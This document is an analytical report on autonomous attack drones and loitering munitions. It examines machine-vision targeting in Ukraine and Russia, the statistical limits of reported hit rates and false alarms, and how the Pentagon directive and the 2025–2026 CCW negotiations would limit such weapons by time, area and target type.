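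The neighbours also tried to limit the harm from drones that did arrive. Over the summer NATO decided to upgrade its Baltic air-policing mission to air defence, which gives pilots more freedom to destroy threatening objects. Estonia plans more radars and acoustic sensors, and Latvia reinforced its eastern border. Reuters' *Finland closes airspace, restricts maritime traffic near Russia over drone risk* (2026) reports that in July Finland closed part of its airspace and restricted shipping near the Russian border because of the risk of stray drones. Traficom sent formal complaints about the interference to Russia and to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications.

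Public warnings also caused problems. After the Auvere strike, Estonia sent a nationwide alarm that did not specify the affected region. At 3.49 a.m. on 15 May, the authorities told people in the Helsinki region to go indoors, and they lifted the alert at 7.06 with no public updates in between, according to Finland Today (2026). Although nothing in the city was hit, some schools told pupils to stay at home, and public transport in the capital region stopped for about an hour.

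Shooting the drones down is difficult. Herem estimated that keeping Estonia's existing air defences ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people all year. Even then, crews could not fire in every direction, because whatever they fire must land somewhere and Estonia avoids firing towards Russia. Finnish forces followed two stray drones in May but decided not to shoot because the border was too close.

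Latvia ran into the same difficulty on 1 November, when it sent an interceptor drone after the Geran. The interceptor failed to hit it, and the Geran left Latvian airspace at 7.16 p.m. Three minutes later the interceptor was nearing the Russian border, so soldiers triggered its self-destruct mechanism, according to ERR's *Lätil ebaõnnestus Venemaalt tulnud õhuobjekti allavõtmine püüdurdrooniga* (2026). They could stop it from crossing the border because they were still in contact with it and knew where it was.

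## Drones that recognise their target by machine vision

A drone that flies to fixed coordinates dives whether or not its target is there. With a camera and image-recognition software, it can check for the target before diving, follow a target that moves, and finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. Both sides in Ukraine have adopted the software, in large part because of jamming. According to the website Trench Art, the software spread in 2025 to FPV (first-person-view) drones, small craft that a pilot flies through a live video feed, and in 2026 to larger fixed-wing drones.

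### A fixed program without a list of inputs

A tank looks different from every angle and in every light, so engineers can't describe it to a weapon in numbers they choose themselves, as they can with a radar signal. Instead they collect thousands of images that people have labelled "tank", "lorry" and so on, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its labels mostly match the human ones. The target profile is then whatever distinction the network has learned, which may depend on something the engineers never intended, such as the churned mud around most of the tanks in the pictures.

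During the flight, the drone's neural network marks the objects it finds in each camera frame and gives each one a label and a score. The drone treats an object as a target if it has the right label and a score above a preset threshold. With a lower threshold, the drone finds more targets but also produces more false alarms. Engineers fix both the network and the threshold before launch, so this is still fixed task programming, and the same picture gets the same result every time.

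But nobody can list all the possible pictures the way a planner could list the lines of the Monterey team's table. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> different forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Most of these would be meaningless speckle, but there are still far too many that a camera might record to test them all. Testers can only try a sample and hope it resembles what the drone will meet.

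In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says such software compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand and doesn't understand the situation as an operator would. The second point is fair, but the first makes the software sound easier to inspect than it is. A trained network normally keeps the numbers adjusted during training, not the examples, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers how it will label a school bus.

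### Marking one vehicle or naming a class

Most of the software now in use follows a target that a person has already picked. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) gives the most detailed account, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. In the version made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot sees a lorry on the screen and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the lorry. One algorithm then tracks the lorry while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the outline.

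The Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, uses cruder guidance. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks on to a target and the drone then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025 alone, so this kind of guidance is already routine.

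A drone used this way is a fire-and-forget weapon. It can attack the wrong vehicle if the software loses the marked one and starts tracking another. Suppose the link drops, the marked lorry passes behind a parked bus, and a van comes out on the other side. Software that follows contrast and movement may well continue with the van. Software that also classifies objects has some chance of detecting the switch, though not if a second lorry comes out instead.

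The other way to use machine vision is to name a class of target and let the drone find one. ZIR, another Ukrainian product that CSIS describes, recognises tanks, artillery, air-defence systems and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. A designer might include cars so that the drone can avoid them. But both armies use civilian vehicles to reach the front, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that these are very hard for a drone to target correctly unless it sees uniformed soldiers get in. Planners must either leave cars off the target list and spare much of the enemy's transport, or include them even though the drone can't tell whether a car carries soldiers or a family.

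Observers disagree about how far Ukraine has moved towards letting drones choose their own targets. CSIS's Ukraine study found that people still made the decisions to attack. In 2026, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that what exists is "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking and terminal guidance. An expert interviewed by UNN thought that software helped select targets in practically every video that Ukrainian units release of long-range strikes on Russian supplies.

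Video is weak evidence of whether software or a person steered a drone to its target. ZALA, the maker of the Russian Lancet loitering munition, reported that Lancets had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Some of the weapon's advertised upgrades suggest that software could have guided the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who reviewed the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like manual steering.

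### What happened when Spiderweb's drones lost their link

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small drones to attack Russian strategic aircraft at their bases in an operation it called Spiderweb. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* reports that 41 aircraft were struck, and quotes an SBU statement that the drones combined autonomous algorithms with "manual operator intervention". According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". The warhead then went off automatically on contact with "a specifically designated target".

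SBU sources, however, stressed to Kyiv Post that people had operated the drones in real time from thousands of kilometres away. Both accounts can be true if remote control was the normal method and the preplanned route was the fallback.

It is less clear what the software did in the fallback. The drones may have recognised a bomber by its shape, or they may have flown to where someone knew a bomber was parked. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* cites reports that Ukraine used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data, so that the drones would hit the planes' weak spots. It also says that an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists kept the drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal, but cautions that the full details are not known. Such an autopilot can follow a route without recognising anything. Janes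 noted that a screen-grab from the operation showed this sort of flight between preset points, and thought operators had probably steered the final approach by hand.

The SBU's claim that some drones finished a planned attack without a link is plausible, but it comes from the service that carried out the attack. In that statement, the SBU described a designated target and a planned route, and did not claim that the drones chose their own targets. If that description is accurate, the fallback was closer to a long-range drone's preset mission than to a Harpy's search.

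If the drones did recognise aircraft by sight, an air base was about the easiest place to do it. A strategic bomber is huge, distinctive and parked on open concrete, and almost everything nearby that resembles one is also a military aircraft. A network trained on museum aircraft might have trouble with snow on the wings or with a bomber half hidden behind a fuel truck. It also couldn't tell a working bomber from one that would never fly again, but hitting the wrong one would only waste a drone.

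### Does the V2U choose its own targets?

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that carries a warhead of up to 3 kg. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, said in June 2025 that it could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russian forces were then using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine.

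The HUR had examined the parts of recovered drones. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists a capable computing module, a high-quality camera and a drive loaded with images. The HUR thought the drone could compare these images with the ground below to find its way. The Ukrainian analyst Serhii Beskrestnov reported that a downward-facing laser sensor might help it navigate by the shape of the terrain. These parts could run target-recognition software, but a drone could also carry all of them only for navigation. Calibre Defence reported that the HUR also indicated that an operator could fly the V2U by video.

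The best physical evidence that V2U drones can attack without an operator comes from their wreckage. According to CSIS's study of Russia, V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. If the wreckage is typical, the later V2Us must have completed their attacks without an operator, because nobody could have steered them remotely.

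This doesn't show how they attacked. A drone without a radio could fly to preset coordinates and dive, look for one particular building, or search for anything that fits a class. CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely used network for finding objects in images, which suggests that it searches for a class of target. But CSIS also says the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 is normally used to classify objects. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. That level of confidence seems about right, because the claim that the drone picks its own targets still comes mainly from Ukrainian intelligence and technical specialists, who have direct access to the wreckage but are also on one side of the war.

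CSIS also describes a reported attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a sign that the drones chose the target themselves and made decisions as a group.

The date weakens that reading, because wreckage from the following two months still contained modems, so someone could have redirected the drones in May. The drones may still have acted alone. Even then, they could have left the route without revising their own instructions, because a fixed program can include a branch for attacking any cluster of vehicles along the way. CSIS suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this inference.

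### How often guided drones hit

The newest test with published rules took place in Ukraine. Seven companies took part, the country's Ministry of Defence reported on 8 September 2026 in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed.

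That is a good result, but it doesn't establish a hit rate. If every company's drone hit three times in four, about six of the seven should pass. If the true rate were only 60 per cent, six or more would still pass nearly one time in four. The ministry also claimed that the number of hits by AI-guided drones had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. That number would go up simply because units were launching more of these drones.

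Other recent figures are less precise. The president of the American company Shield AI told Aviation Week (*Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, 2026) that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts. That figure comes from the company's own data. For FPV quadcopters in general, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Ukrainian sources usually put effectiveness at 20 to 50 per cent, with large differences between units, and warned that the data are fragmentary.

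The Fourth Law's guidance module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that all ten early test launches hit, but that one Ukrainian brigade reported a success rate of about 50 per cent in its first 20 combat uses. Both samples are very small, but a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 100 times if the module worked equally well in both settings. The company claims two to four times as many hits with the module as without it, but nobody had published independent test data when Defence Matters reported that claim.

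In the best-known comparison, from March 2025, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation in the final approach raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS describes this as three to four times better, which is true from a starting rate of 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent it would be seven or eight times better. CSIS also reports that a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form, since at a 12 per cent success rate each hit takes about eight drones on average.

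These ranges come from interviews, not from a trial in which the same crews attacked the same kinds of target with and without the software. How much the software appears to help also depends heavily on which pilots are compared. Frontline operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. The brigade's 50 per cent with the new module is therefore no better than a very good pilot's rate without it. The main benefit may be that novices can match very good pilots after little training, since CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

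The rates also depend on which flights they include. Suppose crews launch 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on, and 30 of those hit. The software's success rate is 75 per cent of the drones that locked on, or 30 per cent of all those launched. Both figures are correct, but a seller will probably quote the higher one.

Sources define a hit differently. In CSIS's Ukraine study it means landing within a "reasonable radius", so a drone is likely to strike a tank somewhere but may not hit the part that would destroy it. Ukraine's official statistics count hits confirmed by video, with 819,737 recorded in 2025, almost a third of them on people, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Units earn bonus points for each confirmed hit, and the video requirement limits exaggeration. However, a count of hits without a count of launches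 gives no success rate, and a drone that has lost its link can't send back video of its impact.

None of these figures measures how often a drone attacks something it should not. The ministry's description of the September test scenario mentions only the target vehicle, so a drone that locked on to every vehicle it saw could have passed.

### When the pictures change

Engineers can use a network's accuracy on test images to estimate its accuracy on similar images. If the images in use differ systematically from the training images, accuracy usually falls, a problem researchers call distribution shift. A network trained on summer photographs may rely on tracks in the mud, which disappear under snow. A new camera or a lower flying height can also reduce accuracy, even if the target has not changed.

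The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) argues that drones with learned software can do the tasks they were trained for but cannot adapt to the battlefield on their own, so people have to modify and retrain the network for new or complex surroundings. CSIS's interviews in Ukraine support this. Bad weather and cluttered surroundings still make recognition worse, as they did for older systems, and decoys such as inflatable tanks can confuse the software. The same study also says the software can see through decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes. Both could be true at different times, because a network may do well against the decoys in its training images but fail when the enemy builds new ones.

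Distribution shift could explain the drop from ten hits in ten tests to about ten in 20 combat uses, but so could jamming before the drone locked on, Russian fire, inexperienced crews or faulty fuzes. The results are good evidence that test performance may not carry over to combat, but they do little to establish that unfamiliar images caused the drop.

Regular retraining is the usual remedy. According to CSIS, the Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system, in versions for air bases and field units, that retrains recognition networks on images from the user's own drones. Retraining happens between flights, so the network stays fixed during each mission. But each retraining produces a different network, to which earlier test results no longer apply. A network retrained on last week's images may be better at finding the tanks seen that week but more likely to mistake tractors for tanks, and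 nobody will know unless someone tests it on tractors again.

The drone also may not detect that an image is unlike anything in its training set. The network that identifies each object also produces the confidence score, so the score can be high even for an unfamiliar image.

### Ten targets and a thousand other vehicles

Even if its detector performs as well in combat as in testing, a drone can often attack the wrong vehicle when other vehicles far outnumber targets. Suppose the software detects 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. In an area with 10 targets and 1,000 other vehicles, it will flag an average of 9.5 targets and 10 other vehicles, so slightly more than half of the vehicles it flags will not be targets.

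In general, the share of flagged vehicles that really are targets is

*sT* / (*sT* + *fN*)

where *T* is the number of targets, *s* is the share of them that the software finds, *N* is the number of other vehicles and *f* is the share of those that it wrongly flags. The table changes one thing at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Search area | Targets flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
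|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets, 1,000 others | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 10 targets, 20 others | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 10 targets, 10,000 others | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 targets, 1,000 others, after the images change and the software finds 80% and wrongly flags 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| No targets, 1,000 others | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The software is the same in every row except the fourth. The traffic changes, and a test of the software cannot measure that. A planner needs to know roughly how many other vehicles are in the area, just as a crew launching an anti-ship missile needs to know about the merchant ships.

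A single-mission drone makes this worse in one respect, because it attacks the first match instead of producing a list for someone to check. If it meets the vehicles of the first row in random order, it will probably dive on a wrong one. A test that measured only whether drones hit what they had locked on to could still show an excellent hit rate, because it would count accurate hits on wrong vehicles as successes.

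The 1 per cent must also apply to the whole time a vehicle is in view, so a developer's error rate per image does not give the planner the figure needed. If the software has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each image and analyses ten images, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10 per cent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In successive video frames they are not, so the true figure would be lower.

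The false-alarm rate wouldn't be very hard to measure. If the software flagged none of about 300 ordinary vehicles, testers could claim with the usual 95 per cent confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent. They could run the software on recorded video, without destroying any drones. But the 300 vehicles would have to resemble the traffic where the drone will fly, because the rate could differ for other traffic, a problem known as distribution shift.

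### How well the defenders' reply holds up

Supporters of these drones can reply that a sensible military wouldn't send one to search among 1,000 civilian vehicles. It would train the drone on a narrow class of target, let it guide itself only at the very end of its flight, and have a person choose the area. Each of these precautions reduces the risk.

Limiting a drone to a narrow class of targets helps when those targets have a distinctive shape. Calibre Defence thinks recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers is very achievable for this reason. If a drone searches only for tanks and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other vehicles, the chance of a false alarm among 1,000 other vehicles is about one in ten. But armies also want to hit lorries, cars and people on foot, and these classes include civilians and their vehicles. A vehicle's shape, like a radar signal, also doesn't show which side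 it belongs to.

The short final phase is the strongest part of the reply, at least when an operator has marked the target. A drone that takes control 500 metres from the target may have five vehicles in view instead of 1,000, and the operator has already chosen which one to hit. At 90 km/h, it covers that distance in 20 seconds. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack in that time, as with a shell in flight, but the planners need the operator's judgement to stay correct for only those 20 seconds.

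Bode and Watts want states to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it could make particular attacks harder to predict, explain and hold someone accountable for. Their argument is strong against a drone that picks its target from a class, but weaker against one that follows a marked lorry, since the operator can explain exactly which vehicle was the target and why. A ban covering both would also remove software that can help keep the drone on that lorry when a van passes in front of it.

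The argument that the drone acts alone only in a short final phase does not apply to a V2U without a modem, if the HUR is right about how it works. CSIS puts the battery-powered version's range at 40 to 60 km. With no operator to fly it close and mark a vehicle, the planners have to rely on the target class and the area they choose.

Choosing the area can work well if the drone gets there. An army that knows a stretch of road carries only military traffic is in the position described in the table's second row, or a better one. But the expert who told UNN that an operator could bring a drone to the target area before it searched alone also saw a risk in longer flights. He warned that if a drone had to fly 200 km by itself, an error along the way could make it a danger to civilians or to its own side.

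The last row of the table covers a drone that has drifted into the wrong area, where there are no targets and every match is a mistake. A narrow target profile can make such a drone safer than one that dives on coordinates alone. Over Estonian farmland, a drone looking for tanks will probably find none and do whatever its program specifies for a failed search, whereas one looking for lorries will find one on the first main road.

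## Limits on duration, area and targets in policy and law

A military that builds a drone to hunt lorries decides how long and how far the drone may search, unless a rule limits that choice. The United States has had such a rule since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Governments meeting in Geneva have since drafted similar limits for a possible international agreement. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to finish it.

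### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a set time and area. If it can't, it must stop or get input from its operator before continuing. A weapon without a radio link can't get that input, so for most single-mission weapons the requirement amounts to a stopping rule that engineers build in beforehand.

A clock can enforce the time limit, but the area limit still depends on the weapon's own estimate of its position.

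According to the March 2026 *Defense Primer* from the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, the directive was last updated in January 2023, and the Pentagon must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. Congress also requires notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

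The directive is internal department policy, so officials can rewrite it, as Hegseth did with the mine policy in 2025, or waive it for a particular weapon. A treaty would be harder to get out of, which is a large part of why supporters want one and probably also of why others resist it.

### What the Red Cross wants to limit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that goes further than existing international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought. It set out its proposals in *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the group's last session in August and September. The ICRC urged governments to keep the detailed measures on human control in the draft they were discussing. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), these measures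 included limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements.

The ICRC also asked for two additions on targets. The first would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

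The second would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only because of how they are used, so they can become civilian objects again in a way that a tank does not. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to carrying civilians. A weapon programmed on Monday to attack the bus could hit it on Tuesday, when it is a civilian object again.

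Among weapons in service, a Harpy set to attack air-defence radars would satisfy the second addition, and so would a Brimstone set to search for armoured vehicles. A drone set to attack cars and lorries would not, even on a road that the enemy's army uses every day.

But the restriction works only if the target profile can encode it. The Exocets of 1982 searched for a large radar echo, and no setting could have limited them to warships. The restriction also doesn't distinguish between sides, so planners would still have to keep a neutral country's radar out of the search area by other means.

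### The clauses of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The *Rolling text* (2025), with a status date of 18 December 2025, opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

Section III sets out prohibitions and then, in paragraph 7, five measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. Measure A is about the chain of command, and measures B to E propose the limits of a fixed mission as rules.

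Under Measure B, states should ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. One way is to limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The measure contains no figures, so a duration limit could be 20 minutes or nine hours. Whether a limit is short enough depends on whether people can still anticipate the effects. That seems the right test, but two governments could apply it to the same weapon and disagree.

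A weapon that destroys itself when it attacks can engage only once, but this does little to limit an operation in which an army launches 200 of them. The December wording applies to "the scale of the operation", which could mean the whole launch. However, it also refers to the number of engagements that the systems "can undertake autonomously", which a manufacturer would probably count per weapon.

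Under **Measure C**, states should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Fixed task programming satisfies this automatically, so both the Monterey team's mission table and the Kettering Bug would pass.

The measure rules out a weapon that extends its own search when it finds nothing. It allows a branch that people wrote beforehand, such as "if there is no radar, look for lorries", because following a branch leaves the parameters unchanged. It does not address an enemy who falsifies the drone's position without changing the parameters.

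Under Measure D, weapons should be possible to deactivate in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. This resembles the rule that governments set for torpedoes in 1907 and uses terms from the law on mines. The "and/or" allows weapons without a radio link, which nobody can switch off after launch but which can carry a timer.

Measure D is loosely drafted, however. Grammatically, "in a timely manner" applies to deactivation by a person, not to the built-in mechanisms. A weapon with a timer set for five years would meet the wording of measure D, and only the limit on duration in measure B would restrict it. Measure D also sets no maximum failure rate for the mechanisms, whereas Amended Protocol II sets one for scattered anti-personnel mines. Given what happened in Kuwait, measure D looks incomplete without one.

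Under Measure E, states would keep the weapon's operation within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely. The ICRC reads this as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the text doesn't include the words "by nature". The perimeter has the same weakness as the area limit in the Pentagon's directive.

The strongest clause for these purposes is in paragraph 2 of the same section. It prohibits using lethal autonomous weapons when nobody can foresee and contain the effects of their attacks to the extent that IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". Because of the quoted phrase, the clause also covers planning assumptions. A planner who knows that an enemy is spoofing navigation signals along a border can't satisfy it by pointing to a programmed perimeter, because the spoofing may make that perimeter ineffective.

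### What happened to the clauses in September

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September, the second-last day of the session. On the evening of the 4th he proposed that delegates stop the clock and return at 7.30 to finish. The GGE adopted the report by consensus that night. The chair later gave the date of adoption as 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

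The July draft kept measures B, C and D in paragraph 36. It had already lost part of measure E, judging by the ICRC's complaint in August that drafters had removed the restriction on targets. The table compares the December measures with accounts of the later texts.

| Measure in December 2025 | July draft | Evidence on the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| B: limits on target types, duration, area and engagements | Kept | Not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists |
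| C: no significant change of mission parameters by the system | Kept; in Human Rights Watch's summary, only a human can change them | Türkiye referred to such a clause hours before adoption |
| D: deactivation or a built-in stopping mechanism | Kept, as an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon | Not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists |
| E: defined perimeter | Limits on "space" kept; Human Rights Watch mentions no separate perimeter | Unclear |
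| E: military objects only | Removed | Human Rights Watch does not report that it came back |

The absence of complaints suggests that the limits on time and area were not deleted. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch told the GGE that paragraph 36 was among the key elements to maintain, and it named these limits one by one. If governments had deleted the limits on time and area three days later, it would very likely have protested, though it might not have listed a clause that survived in weaker words.

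The evidence for measure C comes from an unofficial United Nations transcript of the 4 September meeting, produced by speech-recognition software. Türkiye's delegate said her government understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". This suggests that the clause on mission parameters was still in the text, since her statement would make little sense otherwise.

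The wording of measure C may have changed, though. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said on 3 September that he now used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were ambiguous. If that applies to measure C, a weapon could still make changes to its mission that somebody considers immaterial. "Material" doesn't seem much clearer than "significant", since a ten-minute extension to a search that might be immaterial over a desert could be very material over a motorway at rush hour.

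Human Rights Watch says the adopted report is significantly weaker and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". It lists four groups of deletions:

- references to design and development
- references to international law other than IHL
- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The first and last of these matter most for single-mission weapons. A crew cannot add a self-destruct mechanism to a munition in the field or reprogram it after launch. Designers therefore exercise much of the control over such a weapon, and a rule that covers only use affects them indirectly, by making some weapons unlawful to fire.

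Removing the reliability requirement weakened the standard for stopping mechanisms. The July draft required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. In September the chair tried to keep this language by adding explanations of the terms, but failed. He later told a preparatory meeting that the adopted measures rest on a requirement that the use of the weapons, and their anticipated effects in different circumstances, "can be understood". A weapon could meet this much weaker requirement even if its users knew that one timer in ten would fail.

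His account of the law, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, differs slightly from Human Rights Watch's. He said that human judgement and control ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be broader than IHL. He also said that the report specifies how people exercise that control, which again suggests that paragraph 36 kept some of its detail.

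The chair had already removed a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing and other issues. It was probably the December clause against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

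### Which weapons the rules would cover

The December text characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. Without this provision, almost no weapon would qualify, because someone always sets those parameters.

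Before the GGE adopted the final version, the chair put on record that the characterisation was understood to depend on what the system "is capable of", not on its main function or the purpose for which it was designed. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

He then explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they instead give the system a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack, it remains within the characterisation. By implication, the characterisation excludes a system that attacks only a group people have determined. The phrase closely matches the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

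The table applies this explanation to some of the weapons from earlier sections. The results are interpretations, and governments could dispute several of them.

| Weapon | Who determines the target | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone on a preset route, without target recognition | People choose the coordinates | Not covered |
| FPV drone that can only follow a marked vehicle | The operator marks it | Not covered |
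| Exocet in 1982 | The pilots picked one ship, but the seeker compared echoes | Probably not covered |
| CAPTOR mine | The mine, within a class of submarine sounds | Covered |
| Harpy | The weapon, within a class of radar signals | Covered |
| Harop | The operator or the weapon, depending on the mode | Probably covered, because it is capable of both |
| Brimstone searching an area | The missile, within a class of vehicles | Covered, unless the crew have determined the particular vehicles |
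| V2U without a modem | The drone, if Ukrainian intelligence is right | Covered if so |
| Gator anti-tank mine | The mine reacts to any large vehicle that disturbs its magnetic field | Open to argument |

It is unclear whether the Gator is covered, because a mine set off by a vehicle doesn't obviously "identify" or "select" anything. The December text allowed for certain types of system to be excluded later, and governments that use mines have a reason to ask for such an exclusion.

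Whether a crew firing Brimstone missiles have determined a specific group of targets or only a class can depend on what they knew before launch. If a scout reports ten tanks in a wood and the crew send missiles to attack those ten, they have determined a specific group. If they send the same missiles to the same wood because tanks often hide there, they have given only a class. The missiles run the same program in both cases, and would attack an eleventh armoured vehicle that drove in after launch, even if it were an armoured ambulance.

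It is unclear how this fits with a test of capability. If only capability counts, Brimstone is covered on both days, because it can always choose a target within a class. The chair said that the two sentences must be read "together and consistently", but that doesn't settle the question. Most likely, a weapon is exempt only if it can do nothing except attack what people have determined, but a government that wanted to exempt Brimstone could argue that capability is not the only test.

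The drones in the first row are the most awkward case. They strayed over Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland in 2026, breaking their area limits more visibly than any other weapon that year. The GGE's limits on area would not apply to them in their basic form, because they do not identify or select targets. The limits would apply to a drone that looked for tanks before diving, even though that drone might well be safer. This scope is reasonable for a text about autonomous targeting, but it means that a rule about lethal autonomous weapons would leave one of the main failures of fixed missions to the general law.

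### Two more years

In September the GGE recommended that the treaty's Review Conference, which meets every five years, endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Governments disagreed about the second recommendation.

Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 full members. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), it joined Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year deadline. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve what the experts had left open. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, formally proposed starting negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous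 weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

The conference decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision despite a majority of 70. Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important but said states should decide its forms for themselves. It also argued that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

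According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States helped draft the GGE's eleven guiding principles of 2019, including the principle that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. In September its delegate praised the draft's overall approach and described the remaining work as technical. He wanted the text to state existing law accurately and mark whatever was not law. Human Rights Watch considers some of the resulting changes harmful. Both views can be right, because a sentence that goes beyond existing law is an error if the text is meant to summarize the law, but progress if it is meant to become a treaty.

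The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the GGE received two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The same article, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement.

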